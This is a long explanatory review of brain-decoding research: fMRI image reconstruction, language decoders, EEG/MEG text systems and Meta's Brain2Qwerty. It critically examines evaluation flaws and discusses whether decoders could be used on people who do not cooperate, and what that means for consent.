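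*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) uses made-up but reasonable numbers to show how little a realistic picture proves. If 95% of genuine reconstructions look realistic, and so do 90% of pictures that hardly depend on brain activity, then seeing a realistic picture multiplies the odds that it is genuine by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Picking the right photograph out of 100 is much stronger evidence. If a genuine system succeeds 90% of the time and a spurious one 1% of the time, a success multiplies the odds that the system is genuine by 90. The paper also points out that no processing after the scan can add information about what the person saw. A better generator may use more of the information in the scan, but anything else it adds to the picture is guesswork.

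### What Brain-IT changed

Beliy and colleagues designed Brain-IT to rely less on the generator's guesswork, by getting more information about layout out of the scan.

Brain-IT groups about 40,000 voxels into 128 clusters by what makes them respond, and it uses the same clusters for everybody. A neural network summarises the activity in each cluster and uses these summaries to predict features for separate patches of the picture. Many earlier systems first compressed the whole scan into one summary. One version of the network predicts low-level features, which the system turns into a blurry picture with roughly the right shapes and colours. Another version predicts features related to meaning. A diffusion model then starts from a noisy copy of the blurry picture and refines it to fit the predicted meaning.

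The team also needed more brain data than the scans provided, so they used an encoding model to predict how each person's brain would have responded to about 120,000 photographs that nobody had viewed in the scanner. They added these photographs, paired with the predicted responses, to the training set.

The table gives some of the scores that Beliy and colleagues report, including those for MindEye2, a strong system from 2024. Pixel correlation is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for an unrelated picture. A reconstruction passes the two-way test if its CLIP features are closer to those of the right photograph than to those of another test photograph, so guessing would score 50%.

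| System | Scanning of each person | Pixel correlation | Two-way test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takagi and Nishimoto | 40 hours | 0.246 | 82.1% |
| Brain-Diffuser | 40 hours | 0.273 | 90.9% |
| MindEye2 | 40 hours | 0.322 | 93.0% |
| Brain-IT | 40 hours | 0.386 | 96.4% |
| MindEye2 | 1 hour | 0.195 | 79.2% |
| Brain-IT | 1 hour | 0.331 | 93.0% |

Brain-IT does about as well with one hour of scans from a new person as MindEye2 does with 40 hours. Only the settings for the new person's voxels need fitting, which has consequences for consent. Beliy and colleagues also show recognisable pictures from Brain-IT after only 15 minutes of scanning.

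Beliy and colleagues also tested the two halves of the system separately. The blurry pictures scored 0.505 for structural similarity and 85.8% on the two-way test. The finished pictures scored 0.486 and 96.4%. So the last stage made the subject much easier to recognise but moved the layout slightly further from the original. They acknowledge that the finished pictures sometimes still show the wrong subject or fine detail.

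Most teams reconstruct pictures from recordings long after the scan, but *Real-time Reconstruction of Human Visual Perception from fMRI* (2026) addresses the problem of doing it while the person is still in the scanner.

### The spurious reconstruction critique

Shirakawa and colleagues suspected that the diffusion systems mostly recognised the type of scene and that the generator made up the rest. They reran Brain-Diffuser, Takagi and Nishimoto's system, and the older iCNN, using the code and data the original teams released. On the NSD, all three worked more or less as published, although Takagi and Nishimoto's pictures were slightly worse than in their paper.

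Another test used Deeprecon, a dataset that includes simple artificial shapes and test photographs from categories absent from the training set. The two diffusion systems still produced realistic pictures, but these were much less like what the person had seen. Even plain geometric shapes became realistic images. iCNN's pictures were less polished but stayed reasonably faithful on both datasets.

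Deeprecon has roughly 8,000 scans per person, compared with up to 30,000 in the NSD. Any system might do somewhat worse with less data, but iCNN had the same disadvantage. Kamitani, the senior researcher on the critique, helped to develop iCNN, and Deeprecon was collected for the iCNN study. This doesn't invalidate the comparison, but it would be more convincing if an unconnected group had chosen the test.

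The NSD is less varied than its size suggests. Shirakawa and colleagues mapped the caption features of its photographs and found about 40 clusters, many of which they could describe in a word, such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis". The test photographs fell into the same clusters as the training photographs and often had nearly the same composition. The photographs also come from a public collection, so the image generator may have trained on the test photographs.

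To see how much the overlap mattered, the team removed one cluster at a time from the training data. For example, a translator might be trained without any skiing photographs and then tested on scans of the participant looking at skiing. For many clusters, the translator's predictions were never closest to the correct cluster. Translators trained on the same number of photographs, but with the tested cluster included, did far better. In another test, the team checked whether the predicted CLIP features were closer to those of the photograph on the screen than to those of any of 8,859 training photographs. They almost never were, even though nothing had been removed from the training set.

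There is a mathematical reason for this. With a linear translator, the predicted features for a new scan are always a mixture of the features of the training photographs:

predicted features = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

Here y₁ to y_N are the features of the N training photographs, and the weights m₁ to m_N depend on the new scan. With thousands of photographs, mixtures of their features could in principle describe almost anything. But brain data are noisy, and the standard way of handling noise shrinks the predictions towards the main directions in which the training photographs differ. If the photographs form 40 clusters, the predictions tend to stay near those clusters. Shirakawa and colleagues call this "output dimension collapse". In their simulations, more varied data fixed the problem, but more data of the same kind did not.

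The critique also weakens the usual scores. Suppose that the test photographs fall into k equally large categories, and that a system always gets the category right but knows nothing else. In a two-way test it will win whenever the other photograph is from a different category, and half the time when it is from the same one. Its score will be

1 − 1/(2k)

which is 75% with two categories and 98.75% with 40. The second figure is higher than Brain-IT's 96.4%. Brain-IT may well recover more than the category, but its two-way score can't establish that. Its higher pixel correlation is better evidence, though even this could partly reflect training photographs with similar layouts. Beliy and colleagues' main results all come from the NSD, and the cluster-removal test would be a good one to run on Brain-IT.

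Shirakawa and colleagues also gave each generator the true features of the target photograph instead of features decoded from brain scans. The two diffusion systems produced pictures of similar things that did not look much like the original, while iCNN came close to it. Even perfect translation from brain scans to features would therefore not have made the two diffusion systems accurate. The problem may be smaller in newer systems that use different features, but each would need its own test.

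*MIRAGE* (Kneeland, Torrico Villanueva and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence in defence of diffusion systems. The researchers showed people a target picture and two reconstructions, one from a participant's brain activity for that target and one from the same participant's activity for a different target. People chose the correct reconstruction far more often than chance, and the generator's polish could not explain this because the same system had produced both. The reconstructions remained identifiable when the researchers reduced the diffusion model's influence to almost nothing.

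This is good evidence that the scans contribute something, but weaker evidence that they contribute detail, since telling a surfer from a plate of doughnuts takes only the category. But people also chose correctly when the targets were plain bars at different angles. The bars differ only in layout and resemble nothing in the training photographs, so the scans must contribute at least some information about layout.

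### How published examples are chosen

A diffusion model gives a different picture each time it runs, so researchers have to choose which one to print. Takagi and Nishimoto generated five pictures for each test photograph and showed the one most similar to the original. They disclosed this, but a reader who glances at the figure will think the system is better than it is. If each picture has a one-in-five chance of looking convincing, the best of five will look convincing about two-thirds of the time.

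Shirakawa and colleagues tested the procedure on meaningless data by shuffling each voxel's values across the test scans, so the scans no longer corresponded to the photographs. When they generated five pictures and kept the best, they still got convincing matches. The narrow range of subjects in the NSD makes this easier, because a random picture from the system has a decent chance of showing the right sort of scene.

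In a later report, the Brain-Diffuser team generated five pictures and showed three chosen at random, which is a much better practice.

Kneeland and colleagues show the best-scoring of ten outputs in their main figures, and put typical and worst cases in a supplement. MIRAGE also selects among candidates each time it runs, generating 16 and keeping the one that best fits a further set of features predicted from the scan. This is legitimate because, unlike picking the candidate closest to the original, it doesn't require having the original, so the program could do the same for a picture that only the person in the scanner had seen.

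### Pictures that people imagine

When someone imagines a picture, researchers have no original to compare the reconstruction with. They can ask the person to picture a memorised photograph of a beach, but the person may leave out the umbrella or imagine a different beach. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, a review of this research, point out that scores therefore measure how well a reconstruction matches what the person was asked to imagine. A perfect reconstruction would lose marks if the person had imagined a different beach, and a system that guessed a typical beach might gain some.

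Early reconstructions of imagined pictures were poor. When Shen and colleagues had people imagine artificial shapes, human judges matched the reconstruction to the right shape 83.2% of the time, but a pixel-by-pixel comparison was right only 51.9% of the time, barely better than guessing. Imagined photographs were not reconstructed well. Koide-Majima and colleagues (2024) later reported 75.6% accuracy for imagined photographs on a two-way test, compared with 50.4% for the older method. Kamitani and Shirakawa dispute this result, saying that Koide-Majima's team selectively reported its best examples and scored pictures with the same kind of features it had used to make them. Their criticism rests on their own reanalysis, which they acknowledge had not been peer-reviewed.

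MIRAGE is the most careful attempt so far to reconstruct imagined pictures. The eight NSD participants memorised a letter for each of 18 things to imagine, then came back for another session. Six were bars and crosses, six were pictures (five photographs and a painting), and six were single words such as "banana" or "mammal". A letter appeared with an empty frame, and the participant had three seconds to picture the matching item inside it. Kneeland and colleagues trained MIRAGE for the four people with complete data, using only their scans from the original study, in which they looked at photographs. The researchers then had 500 people judge the results in online experiments, which included choosing between two reconstructions.

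The table shows how often the judges chose correctly, where guessing would give 50%. MindEye1 is the predecessor of MindEye2.

| System | Seen | Imagined | Drop in points | Drop without the six words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 84.2% | 78.3% | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Brain-Diffuser | 80.1% | 74.0% | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| iCNN | 74.5% | 66.2% | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| MindEye1 | 84.3% | 73.0% | 11.3 | 7.6 |
| MindEye2 | 83.1% | 57.0% | 26.1 | 25.5 |

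The last column is the fairer comparison because it leaves out the six words, which have no seen counterpart. MIRAGE still has the best score for imagined pictures, but Brain-Diffuser's score drops slightly less from seen pictures to imagined ones.

MindEye2 was the best of these systems on the seen photographs but close to guessing on imagined bars and crosses, so progress on seen pictures is a poor guide to progress on imagined ones. Kneeland and colleagues think that its more complicated translator learned quirks of the strong signals produced by looking that are absent from the weaker signals of imagining. MIRAGE went back to simple regression and used fewer image features. Zhang and colleagues note that Takagi and Nishimoto's system did no better than chance in this test, even on pictures people were looking at. The test involved only a dozen pictures from a new session, but the result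 is what one would expect if much of that system's apparent success came from its generator.

MIRAGE's 78.3% is less impressive than it may sound, because the human judges chose between only two options and each scan was an average over several attempts to imagine the same thing. MIRAGE did worse on automatic measures, scoring 57.5% for imagined pictures and 66.7% for seen ones on the two-way CLIP test. It did better with surfers, which are common in the NSD, than with birds, which are rarer. It often filled bars and crosses with random objects in roughly the right arrangement. Kneeland and colleagues do not claim to have decoded what is distinctive about one person's mental images.

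### Putting a remembered video into words

Brain activity during imagination preserves meaning better than layout, so decoding it into a sentence may make more sense than decoding it into a picture. *Mind captioning* (Horikawa, 2025) did this with six people, who each spent about 17 hours in experiments. They watched 2,180 short silent videos, and linear translators learned to use their brain activity to predict the features that a language model computes from captions of the videos. The participants then watched 72 test videos five times each, and in other sessions recalled them with their eyes closed.

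To produce a description, the program starts from a meaningless placeholder. It repeatedly masks or inserts words, has another language model suggest replacements, and keeps the versions whose features best match those predicted from the scan. After 100 rounds, it usually has a readable sentence. The sentence was enough to pick the right video out of 100 about half the time when participants were watching, and nearly 40% of the time when the best participants were recalling a video. Guessing would be right only 1% of the time, so this is a much harder test than choosing between two pictures.

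Horikawa also checked whether the language model was imposing its own sentence structure. Scrambling the words of a description made it fit the brain data less well, so the word order reflected something in the scans. When Horikawa trained the translators on scrambled captions, the descriptions came out scrambled too. These checks are more direct than any in most of the picture studies. But the videos showed mostly ordinary events, and nobody tested whether the method could tell "a man bites a dog" from "a dog bites a man".

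Another problem is that participants read a description of the video before each attempt to recall it. Because the blood response is slow, some of the activity from reading could have carried over into the recall period. Descriptions generated from the reading period were worse than those from recall, and close to chance for most participants. This suggests that reading was not the main source of the recall results, though it may have contributed.

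Horikawa describes the method as "an interpretive interface rather than a literal reconstruction of mental content", and the sentences it produces are not the words that were running through the participant's head. They are in English, although all six participants were native Japanese speakers and one had limited English. They also rarely mention feelings or impressions, whatever the participant may have felt, because the captions used for training described only what was visible.

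### Dreams and unprompted thoughts

Researchers have decoded some of the objects in people's dreams, but with methods that recognise categories or words and do not produce a picture of the dream. Horikawa found that descriptions of recalled videos were reasonably accurate even from a single attempt, which would matter for dreams because nobody can repeat one on request. Horikawa leaves tests of the method on dreams and mind-wandering to future work.

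Zhang and colleagues found that whenever a study in their review scored a reconstruction of something imagined against an actual picture, the participant had already seen that picture and was recalling it on cue. MIRAGE's six words come closest to free imagination, but the researchers chose the words, and judges could only assess whether the reconstruction suited a word like "mammal". Zhang and colleagues suggest asking people to imagine new combinations, such as a red circle above a blue square, so that researchers can draw the correct picture for comparison without ever showing it to participants. People could also sketch afterwards what they had imagined.

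Some people with aphantasia, who cannot form mental images voluntarily, still show patterns in the visual cortex from which a decoder can identify what they were trying to imagine. A decoder might therefore produce an image that the person sincerely denies having had. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reconstructed pictures are not suitable as evidence of what somebody remembers or intends. In a criminal case, a sharp image of a knife might mean that the suspect was picturing one, or only that the generator had turned a vague signal into a familiar object.

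## How did the 2023 language decoder work, and what did it get right?

The University of Texas decoder, built by Jerry Tang, Amanda LeBel, Shailee Jain and Alexander Huth, used a language model to suggest wordings, predicted the brain activity each would cause, and kept the wordings whose predictions came closest to the brain scans. The researchers didn't try to read words off the scans one by one because, while a photograph can stay on a screen as the brain responds to it, someone listening to a story hears several new words between one scan and the next.

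### Learning how one person's brain responds

Three people each spent 16 hours in an fMRI scanner listening to stories, mostly from the podcast *The Moth*. According to a photo caption from NIH, the brain recordings came from members of the lab. The scanner took one scan every two seconds, or 28,800 scans per person.

The team used these scans to train an encoding model for each person. The model needed a description of the stories in numbers, which the team got from GPT-1, a small language model from 2018. As GPT-1 processes a phrase, it computes activations that partly reflect the phrase's meaning, so "I was scared" and "he felt afraid" should get fairly similar numbers. A linear regression then learned how each of these numbers affected the activity in each voxel. Suvakovic, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *The Capacity of Thought*, rebuilt the method using GPT-1's ninth layer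 and the 10,000 voxels that the model could predict best. In simplified form, the prediction for one voxel is

activity at scan t = w₁·x(t−1) + w₂·x(t−2) + w₃·x(t−3) + …

Here x(t−1) is the list of numbers for the words heard one scan earlier, x(t−2) is the list for two scans earlier, and so on. The regression learns a separate set of weights, w, for each delay because blood flow responds to a word over several seconds.

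### Why the decoder guesses many words at once

That delay makes it very hard to run the equation backwards, because more than 20 words can affect a single scan (Freeman, 2023, *Decoder generates language from non-invasive brain scans*). Huth told Freeman that the team always sees "words mashed together". Many different sets of words could produce much the same scan.

A computer can't try every possible string of words. Suvakovic and colleagues' version has a vocabulary of 4,668 words, which allows about 10⁷³ strings of 20 words. The language model is used mainly to avoid spending time on strings that make no sense.

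The search builds up the text a word at a time. If one candidate so far is "she has not", the language model lists likely next words, such as "been" and "even". The encoding model predicts the scans that each longer version would produce, and the program compares these predictions with the real scans. It keeps the best few candidates, drops the others and repeats the process, a method called beam search. It keeps more than one because a word affects the scans for several seconds, so the wording that fits best now may fit badly once later scans come in.

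The decoder can therefore produce only wordings that the language model generates, but better wordings don't help much if the decoder can't use the scans to tell them apart. Suvakovic and colleagues replaced GPT-1 with a model three times as large, but only for generating the wordings. Their score on BLEU-1, roughly the share of words in the output that also appear in the original, rose from 18.5% to 19.5%.

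### Heard stories: the gist, and often the wrong person

The team tested the decoders by playing each person new stories. UT Austin News' *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds* (2023) gives two examples of the output. The table breaks one of them into phrases.

| Heard | Decoded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "I didn't know whether" | "Started" | Wrong: the narrator's indecision has gone |
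| "to scream, cry" | "to scream and cry" | Exact words, plus an extra "and" |
| "or run away" | (nothing) | Missing |
| "Instead, I said" | "and then she just said" | Right gist, wrong speaker |
| "Leave me alone!" | "I told you to leave me alone" | Exact words, after four invented ones |

A reader of the decoded version would learn that someone was upset and told another person to go away, which is impressive given that the scanner measures blood flow. But the reader would also think a woman had started screaming and crying, when the narrator had only been unsure whether to do either.

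In the other example, the participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", and the decoder produced "She has not even started to learn to drive yet". Here too, "I" became "she". Huth told reporters that the decoder "doesn't know who is doing what to whom", and according to Science News the researchers did not know why. This is a serious weakness for many of the uses people worry about, because "I hit him" and "he hit me" have much the same gist.

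The usual measure of accuracy for transcripts is the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

N is the number of words in the original. S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, missing and extra words in the output, counted in whichever way gives the smallest total. The driving licence sentence has seven words and its decoded version has ten, with only "yet" in common. There are six substitutions and three extra words, so the error rate is 9/7, or 129%. The sentence in the table has a lower error rate of 81%, with 13 errors in 16 words.

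Over whole stories, the decoder's word error rate was 92% to 94%. Extra words can only raise the rate, so at least 6% to 8% of the original words matched. The measure gives no credit for a paraphrase. An unrelated sentence about tax law, if it were the same length and also ended in "yet", would get the same 129% as the sentence about learning to drive. The high error rate therefore shows that the decoder is useless for transcription, but not whether it recovered the gist.

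The evidence that the decoder captured the gist comes from other measures. According to NIH, it did much better than chance on several of them. UT Austin News says the decoder's text closely matches the intended meaning of the original about half the time, but doesn't define a close match. It notes that the researchers hand-picked the example segments in its illustration to show typical behaviour.

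The team also tried decoding from three language-related brain regions separately. By most measures, any one of them was enough to beat chance, and two of them could each reproduce most of the word sequences decoded from the whole brain. Information about meaning therefore seems to be quite widely spread, and the decoder doesn't depend on any single region.

### Imagined stories

In the imagined-speech test, participants silently told five one-minute stories they had rehearsed. The decoder was trained only on heard stories, so it could succeed only if hearing and imagining a story produced similar enough brain activity for one model to work on both.

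*Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how the team scored the results. The decoder wrote its own text for each story. The researchers used the list of five stories only afterwards, when they compared the text with recordings of the stories told aloud to find the closest match. This is better than a program that only picks a number from one to five. But a few recognisable ideas in a minute of text would be enough to tell five stories apart, so correct identification is weak evidence of how much of each story the decoder recovered. The participants had also prepared the stories and told them on cue. Yang and colleagues conclude that the experiment doesn't establish that people could use the decoder to say whatever they liked.

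Huth hoped to move to functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), a more portable method that measures the same changes in blood oxygen at a lower resolution. When the team blurred their fMRI scans to imitate it, the decoder got worse but still worked to some extent. Another group has since built an fNIRS system called MindSpeech and tested it on four people. *The current status of foundation models in decoding inner speech* (Sümer-Arpak, Saini and colleagues, 2026) gives its average word error rate as 84%. That is lower than the Texas decoder's, but MindSpeech had an easier task. Its participants composed sentences from a cloud of words on a screen, and the system continued text it had already received. Yang and colleagues point out that the cue words and the language model narrow down the plausible sentences, and that the group would need to test the system with shuffled brain data to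 find out what the recordings add.

### Silent films

Participants also watched four short films without sound. The team compared the decoder's text with audio descriptions for blind and partially sighted viewers and found them more similar than chance would predict. UT Austin News, more modest than some of the coverage, says the decoder accurately described "certain events" in the films.

Huth took this as evidence that the decoder picks up ideas rather than the sounds or grammar of language. That seems right, though the participants may have described the scenes to themselves as they watched. The decoder can only produce English sentences, so it will turn a visual scene into a sentence whether or not the viewer was thinking in words. The output may read like someone's inner voice, but its wording comes from the language model and doesn't show what form the thought took.

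### How much of the text comes from the language model?

The decoder searched through a language model's suggestions, so it would have produced readable English even if the scans were useless. Its above-chance scores show that the Texas scans did contribute something. Later experiments measured more directly how much the scans contributed in other fMRI decoders, and the contribution was often small.

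Ye, Ai and colleagues (2023), in *BrainLLM*, fed brain activity directly into a larger language model, Llama 2, together with the words that came just before the passage to be decoded. As a control, they gave it scans from other passages. On recordings from Huth's group, the word error rate was 89% with the right scans and 91% with the wrong ones. They also showed pairs of outputs to 202 online raters, who judged the output from the right scans closer to the original 48% of the time, chose the output from the wrong scans 39% of the time, and otherwise couldn't tell. In a more sensitive test, the model gave the true continuation a higher probability with the right scans than with the wrong ones in 79% of cases. The brain data helped, but often by too little for a reader to notice.

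Suvakovic and colleagues rebuilt the Texas method and also trained a separate system that passed fMRI data directly to a newer Llama model. Given 100 candidates for the next word, this system ranked the right one first 43% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. It still scored about 43% when they replaced all the brain data with zeros, because the language model had been choosing the word from the preceding text. Even a score 40 times better than chance may therefore not depend on brain data at all. This result doesn't count against the Texas design, which uses the scans differently.

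Newer models have not made fMRI decoders much better at recovering exact words. Yang and colleagues cite a comparison in which the systems had no text to start from. The Texas decoder had a word error rate of 97.0%, BrainLLM 95.4% and a more recent system 95.0%.

### EEG systems that did as well on noise

Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It is much faster and cheaper than fMRI, but the skull blurs the signal. From 2022, several groups reported that they could translate EEG into sentences. Most used ZuCo, a public collection of recordings from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles.

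Jo, Yang and colleagues found a flaw in how these groups had tested their systems (*Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, 2024). At every step, the groups had given their language models the correct previous words instead of the words the models had produced. This practice, known as teacher forcing, is normal in training, but nobody could do it for a patient whose message is unknown. A model that has received "The US president George" has a good chance of getting the next word right without any brain data.

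Jo and colleagues trained and tested the same kind of system on EEG, and then again on random numbers. The table gives the BLEU-1 scores with two language models, BART and T5.

| Language model | Given the correct previous words? | EEG | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | Yes | 39.3% | 39.7% |
| BART | No | 13.7% | 14.2% |
| T5 | Yes | 43.5% | 43.6% |
| T5 | No | 16.6% | 15.5% |

When the model wasn't given the correct previous words, its output usually had nothing to do with what the person was reading. For a lukewarm film review, the output from EEG began "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives". The output from random numbers also began "He was", and went on to describe a degree from the University of Virginia. Yiqun Duan, who co-wrote the critique, had led the development of an earlier EEG-to-text system, DeWave.

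In *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with eight models and also found that EEG and noise were indistinguishable on ZuCo. They blame the recordings, because a person's EEG changes from day to day and ZuCo doesn't include the same person reading the same sentence on different days, which would help a model learn what stays constant. So they collected a new dataset, COFETT, in which participants read sentences and then recalled them silently, repeating each one either 4 or 16 times over several days. They measured how well numbers predicted from the EEG correlated with numbers representing the sentence's meaning, rather than asking for text. With BART, the correlation was 0.15 for EEG and 0.06 for noise.

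This is some evidence that EEG contains information about language, but there are two problems. First, the noise scores for COFETT match those for ZuCo to the last printed digit in all eight models. That would be an extraordinary coincidence if the researchers had run the control separately on the new data, and a control from a different dataset proves much less. Second, the test sentences also appeared in training, so a model could succeed by recognising a familiar sentence. Neither problem rules out a real signal, but an open-ended translator would have to handle sentences it had never encountered.

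Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the BLEU Trap*, tested a newer system called GLIM, which doesn't need the correct previous words. GLIM still wrote fluent sentences when given pure noise. Their own system, SemKey, produces disordered words from noise, as it should. They also checked whether each output was closer in meaning to the right sentence than to 23 others. SemKey succeeded 16.2% of the time, GLIM 10.7%, and one of the original systems 4.2%, which is what guessing would achieve. Yet that original system had the highest BLEU-1 score of the three, because common words like "the" and "was" match almost any sentence.

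SemKey's 16.2% probably reflects real information, but not necessarily much. A system that could correctly answer two yes-or-no questions about a sentence, each splitting the candidates evenly, would narrow 24 candidates to about six, and a guess among those would be right about 17% of the time. SemKey predicts two such things from the EEG: whether the text is a film review or a factual biography, and whether its tone is neutral. It could therefore get its score without recovering any specific words.

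### A shortcut in the timing of words

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) detects the magnetic fields that active neurons produce. It is as fast as EEG with a clearer signal, but the usual scanners fill a room. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, by d'Ascoli and colleagues, reported that its decoder chose the right word from a vocabulary of 50 about 20% of the time. The decoder processed each sentence as a whole, using three seconds of recording from the start of each word.

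Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, noticed that these stretches overlap. If the same bump in the signal appears 0.2 seconds earlier in one stretch than in the one before, the first word took about 0.2 seconds to say, so it is more likely to be "the" than a long word. In their tests, the method scored 22.3% on real MEG recordings and 22.0% on an artificial signal with the same overlaps but no connection to any brain.

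When the decoder had to process each word separately, the real recordings scored 9.5% and the artificial ones 5.8%, so the brain signal was real but weak. Removing the shortcut made the decoder more useful, because its remaining guesses combined better with a language model. With five recordings of each word and a vocabulary of 92 words, Jayalath and Parker Jones reached a word error rate of 36.6%, though they still had to tell the program when each word began. With one recording of each word, the error rate was 65.6%.

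### Typed sentences

Meta's Brain2Qwerty produces much more accurate text than the Texas decoder, mainly because it reads a different kind of brain activity. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (Lévy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. Volunteers in Spain saw a Spanish sentence one word at a time, held it in memory for a second and a half, and then typed it without seeing the letters. The team recorded each volunteer's brain activity with MEG or EEG for about an hour and trained a network to identify each key from the half-second of recording around the key press. None of the test sentences appeared in the training data.

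The final version of the study covered 35 participants and had an average character error rate of 29% with MEG and 65% with EEG, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*. The character error rate is like the word error rate but counts letters, and it tends to be lower for the same text because one wrong letter makes the whole word wrong. If 29% of letters were wrong at random, only about 18% of five-letter words would be correct (0.71⁵). In practice the errors cluster, and some sentences are decoded perfectly.

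Brain2Qwerty mostly decodes finger movements. When it got a letter wrong, it tended to output one from a neighbouring key. When the researchers sorted the network's internal representations into two groups, the groups matched the keys for the left and right hands. A decoder of meaning would be more likely to confuse "car" with "vehicle" than with "cat".

A language model trained on the Spanish Wikipedia then corrects the spelling. For one sentence, the first stage of the network produced "LAS TANGPAS RE UDNNDL SLINDIIS". The second stage, which uses the context of the whole sentence, changed this to "LAS GEOOLAS REDICEN LOS NUMEIOS", and the language model corrected it to "LAS TEORIAS REDUCEN LOS NUMEROS", exactly what the person had read. With the weaker EEG signal, the same process could turn a sentence about challenges into a meaningless string of real Spanish words, including the words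 for "jealousy" and "acts".

Lévy and colleagues also credit the language model with correcting people's typing mistakes. In their most striking example, someone typed "EK BENEFUCUI SYOERA KIS RUESGIS" and the system produced the intended "EL BENEFICIO SUPERA LOS RIESGOS". All ten wrong letters are one key to the left of the right ones, so the typist's right hand had probably slipped sideways. The fingers would have made nearly the usual movements, and a decoder of movements could get many of those letters right without a language model and without reading the typist's intention.

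Zhang, Levy and colleagues described a second version in June 2026, in *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*. They recorded nine people for ten hours each while the participants typed a total of 22,000 sentences. The average word error rate was 39%, and for the best participant, half the sentences had at most one wrong word. This system uses a large language model to draw on the meaning of the sentence as well as its letters, so it relies less on movement alone than the first version did. Accuracy was still improving as the team added data, but each further gain required multiplying the amount of recording.

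The Texas decoder and Meta's system do different tasks, so the figures of 39% and 92% don't show that Meta's is more than twice as good at reading thoughts. The Texas decoder is designed to recover the meaning of something a person heard or imagined, while Meta's system recovers a sentence the person is typing. Meta's system is therefore less like mind-reading. It is also less useful for now to the patients it is meant for, because people with severe paralysis cannot type, as The Next Web (2026) points out. Lévy and colleagues suggest that such patients might imagine typing instead, but then the program would have no key presses to show which letter the person meant, or when.

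## Can a brain decoder be used on someone who does not cooperate?

Nobody has yet shown that a brain decoder can read the thoughts of someone who refuses to take part. Taking part requires lying still in a scanner, supplying recordings to train the decoder, and paying attention to whatever the researchers want to decode. But someone might do the first two for a medical study, or because of a threat, without agreeing to have their thoughts decoded.

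### What the Texas team found in 2023

The scanner is the most obvious obstacle. Huth told UT Austin News that a person needs to spend up to 15 hours in an MRI machine, "being perfectly still" and listening closely to stories, before the decoder works really well. The machine costs millions of dollars and fills a room, so nobody could be scanned without noticing.

The team tested whether they could skip the training by using a decoder built for one person on somebody else. The results were unintelligible.

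The researchers also tested whether people could resist a decoder already trained on their brain activity. With a willing listener, the decoder captured the meaning of a story better than chance at 72% to 82% of the time points, according to Scientific American. Participants then listened to a story while silently naming and imagining animals, or while telling themselves a different story. The decoder could not recover the story they were hearing in either case. Huth said it "just kind of fell apart entirely". Discover also lists mental arithmetic as a way to resist, but NIH's summary mentions only the animal and storytelling tasks.

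Attention affected the decoder's output even when participants weren't trying to resist. Scimex's *Mind-reading device can tell the story you're imagining* describes a test in which two stories played at the same time and participants listened to one while ignoring the other. The decoder's output followed the story they were listening to.

These results are encouraging, but the participants were hiding what they heard, and an interrogator would want to know what a suspect was thinking. Suppressing your own thoughts may be much harder than blocking out a podcast, especially for hours. The participants also knew when the decoder was in use, and someone who didn't know would have no reason to resist it by naming animals.

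Discover's article correctly says that interrogators could not extract anything useful without cooperation, because the decoder needs so much training on each person. But a threat can produce cooperation. A prisoner who fears punishment might lie still and listen to stories for 15 hours.

### How much data does a new person have to supply?

Neuroscientist Martin Schrimpf of the Swiss university EPFL guessed, in Scientific American, that decoders would need less customisation for each person as researchers found more similarities between people's brains. Huth, also a neuroscientist, told the magazine he thought that more accurate decoders would need even more precise customisation.

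Huth's own lab then cut the training time sharply. Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, described a way to transfer a decoder from one person to another, and they published a fuller study in *Current Biology* in February 2025. They trained decoders the long way on "reference" participants, who each listened to 10 hours of stories. A new participant only had to hear some of the same stories, or watch some of the same silent films, as the reference participants. From these matching recordings, a program called a converter learned to predict the reference person's brain activity from the new person's:

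predicted reference activity = C × new person's activity

Here C is a large table of weights fitted by linear regression. When the new person then listens to an unfamiliar story, the converter translates their scans into the activity the reference person would probably have had, and the existing decoder uses that as its input.

The 2024 experiment had three participants. Each took a turn as the new person while the other two served as references. The table shows how closely the decoded text matched the meaning of a test story, measured in standard deviations above chance.

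| Decoder | Recordings from the new person | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on that person alone | 10 hours of stories | 15.3 |
| Transferred using stories | 70 minutes of stories | 9.2 |
| Transferred using films | 70 minutes of silent films | 8.3 |

The transferred decoders scored a little over half as well as the personal one, but that doesn't mean they recovered half the meaning. They did better than personal decoders trained on the same small amount of data. Three participants are too few to tell how much the results would vary in the wider population.

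The output was recognisably related to the story. In an example from Live Science's *AI 'brain decoder' can read a person's thoughts*, the speaker was a waitress in an ice cream parlour who didn't know what she wanted to do, except that it wasn't that job. The decoder transferred using films produced "I was at a job I thought was boring" and a reference to taking orders. Live Science's full headline includes the phrase "with just a quick brain scan and almost no training", which understates the 70 minutes spent in an MRI machine.

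So the new person still has to lie motionless and watch or listen to material that the reference participants also experienced, because the converter learns from brain recordings made during that time. The person must also cooperate during the decoding afterwards. *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia* (Airhart, 2025) reports that people could still make the results unusable by thinking about something else.

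But the new person no longer has to supply any language. The team wanted this for people with aphasia, who can have trouble understanding speech as well as producing it. The more worrying effect is on consent, because someone who agrees to watch Pixar films in a scanner would not expect the recordings to be useful for decoding sentences. Tang and Huth point this out themselves, and argue that people need to know what their brain data can be used for.

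Picture decoders such as Brain-IT also need only about an hour of scans from a new person, but that person has to look at photographs during the scans and then at the picture to be reconstructed. A spy would learn little from the reconstruction, because whoever runs the scanner has usually chosen the picture. Reconstructing an imagined picture would reveal more, but in the best experiments people cooperated by imagining an item on cue several times.

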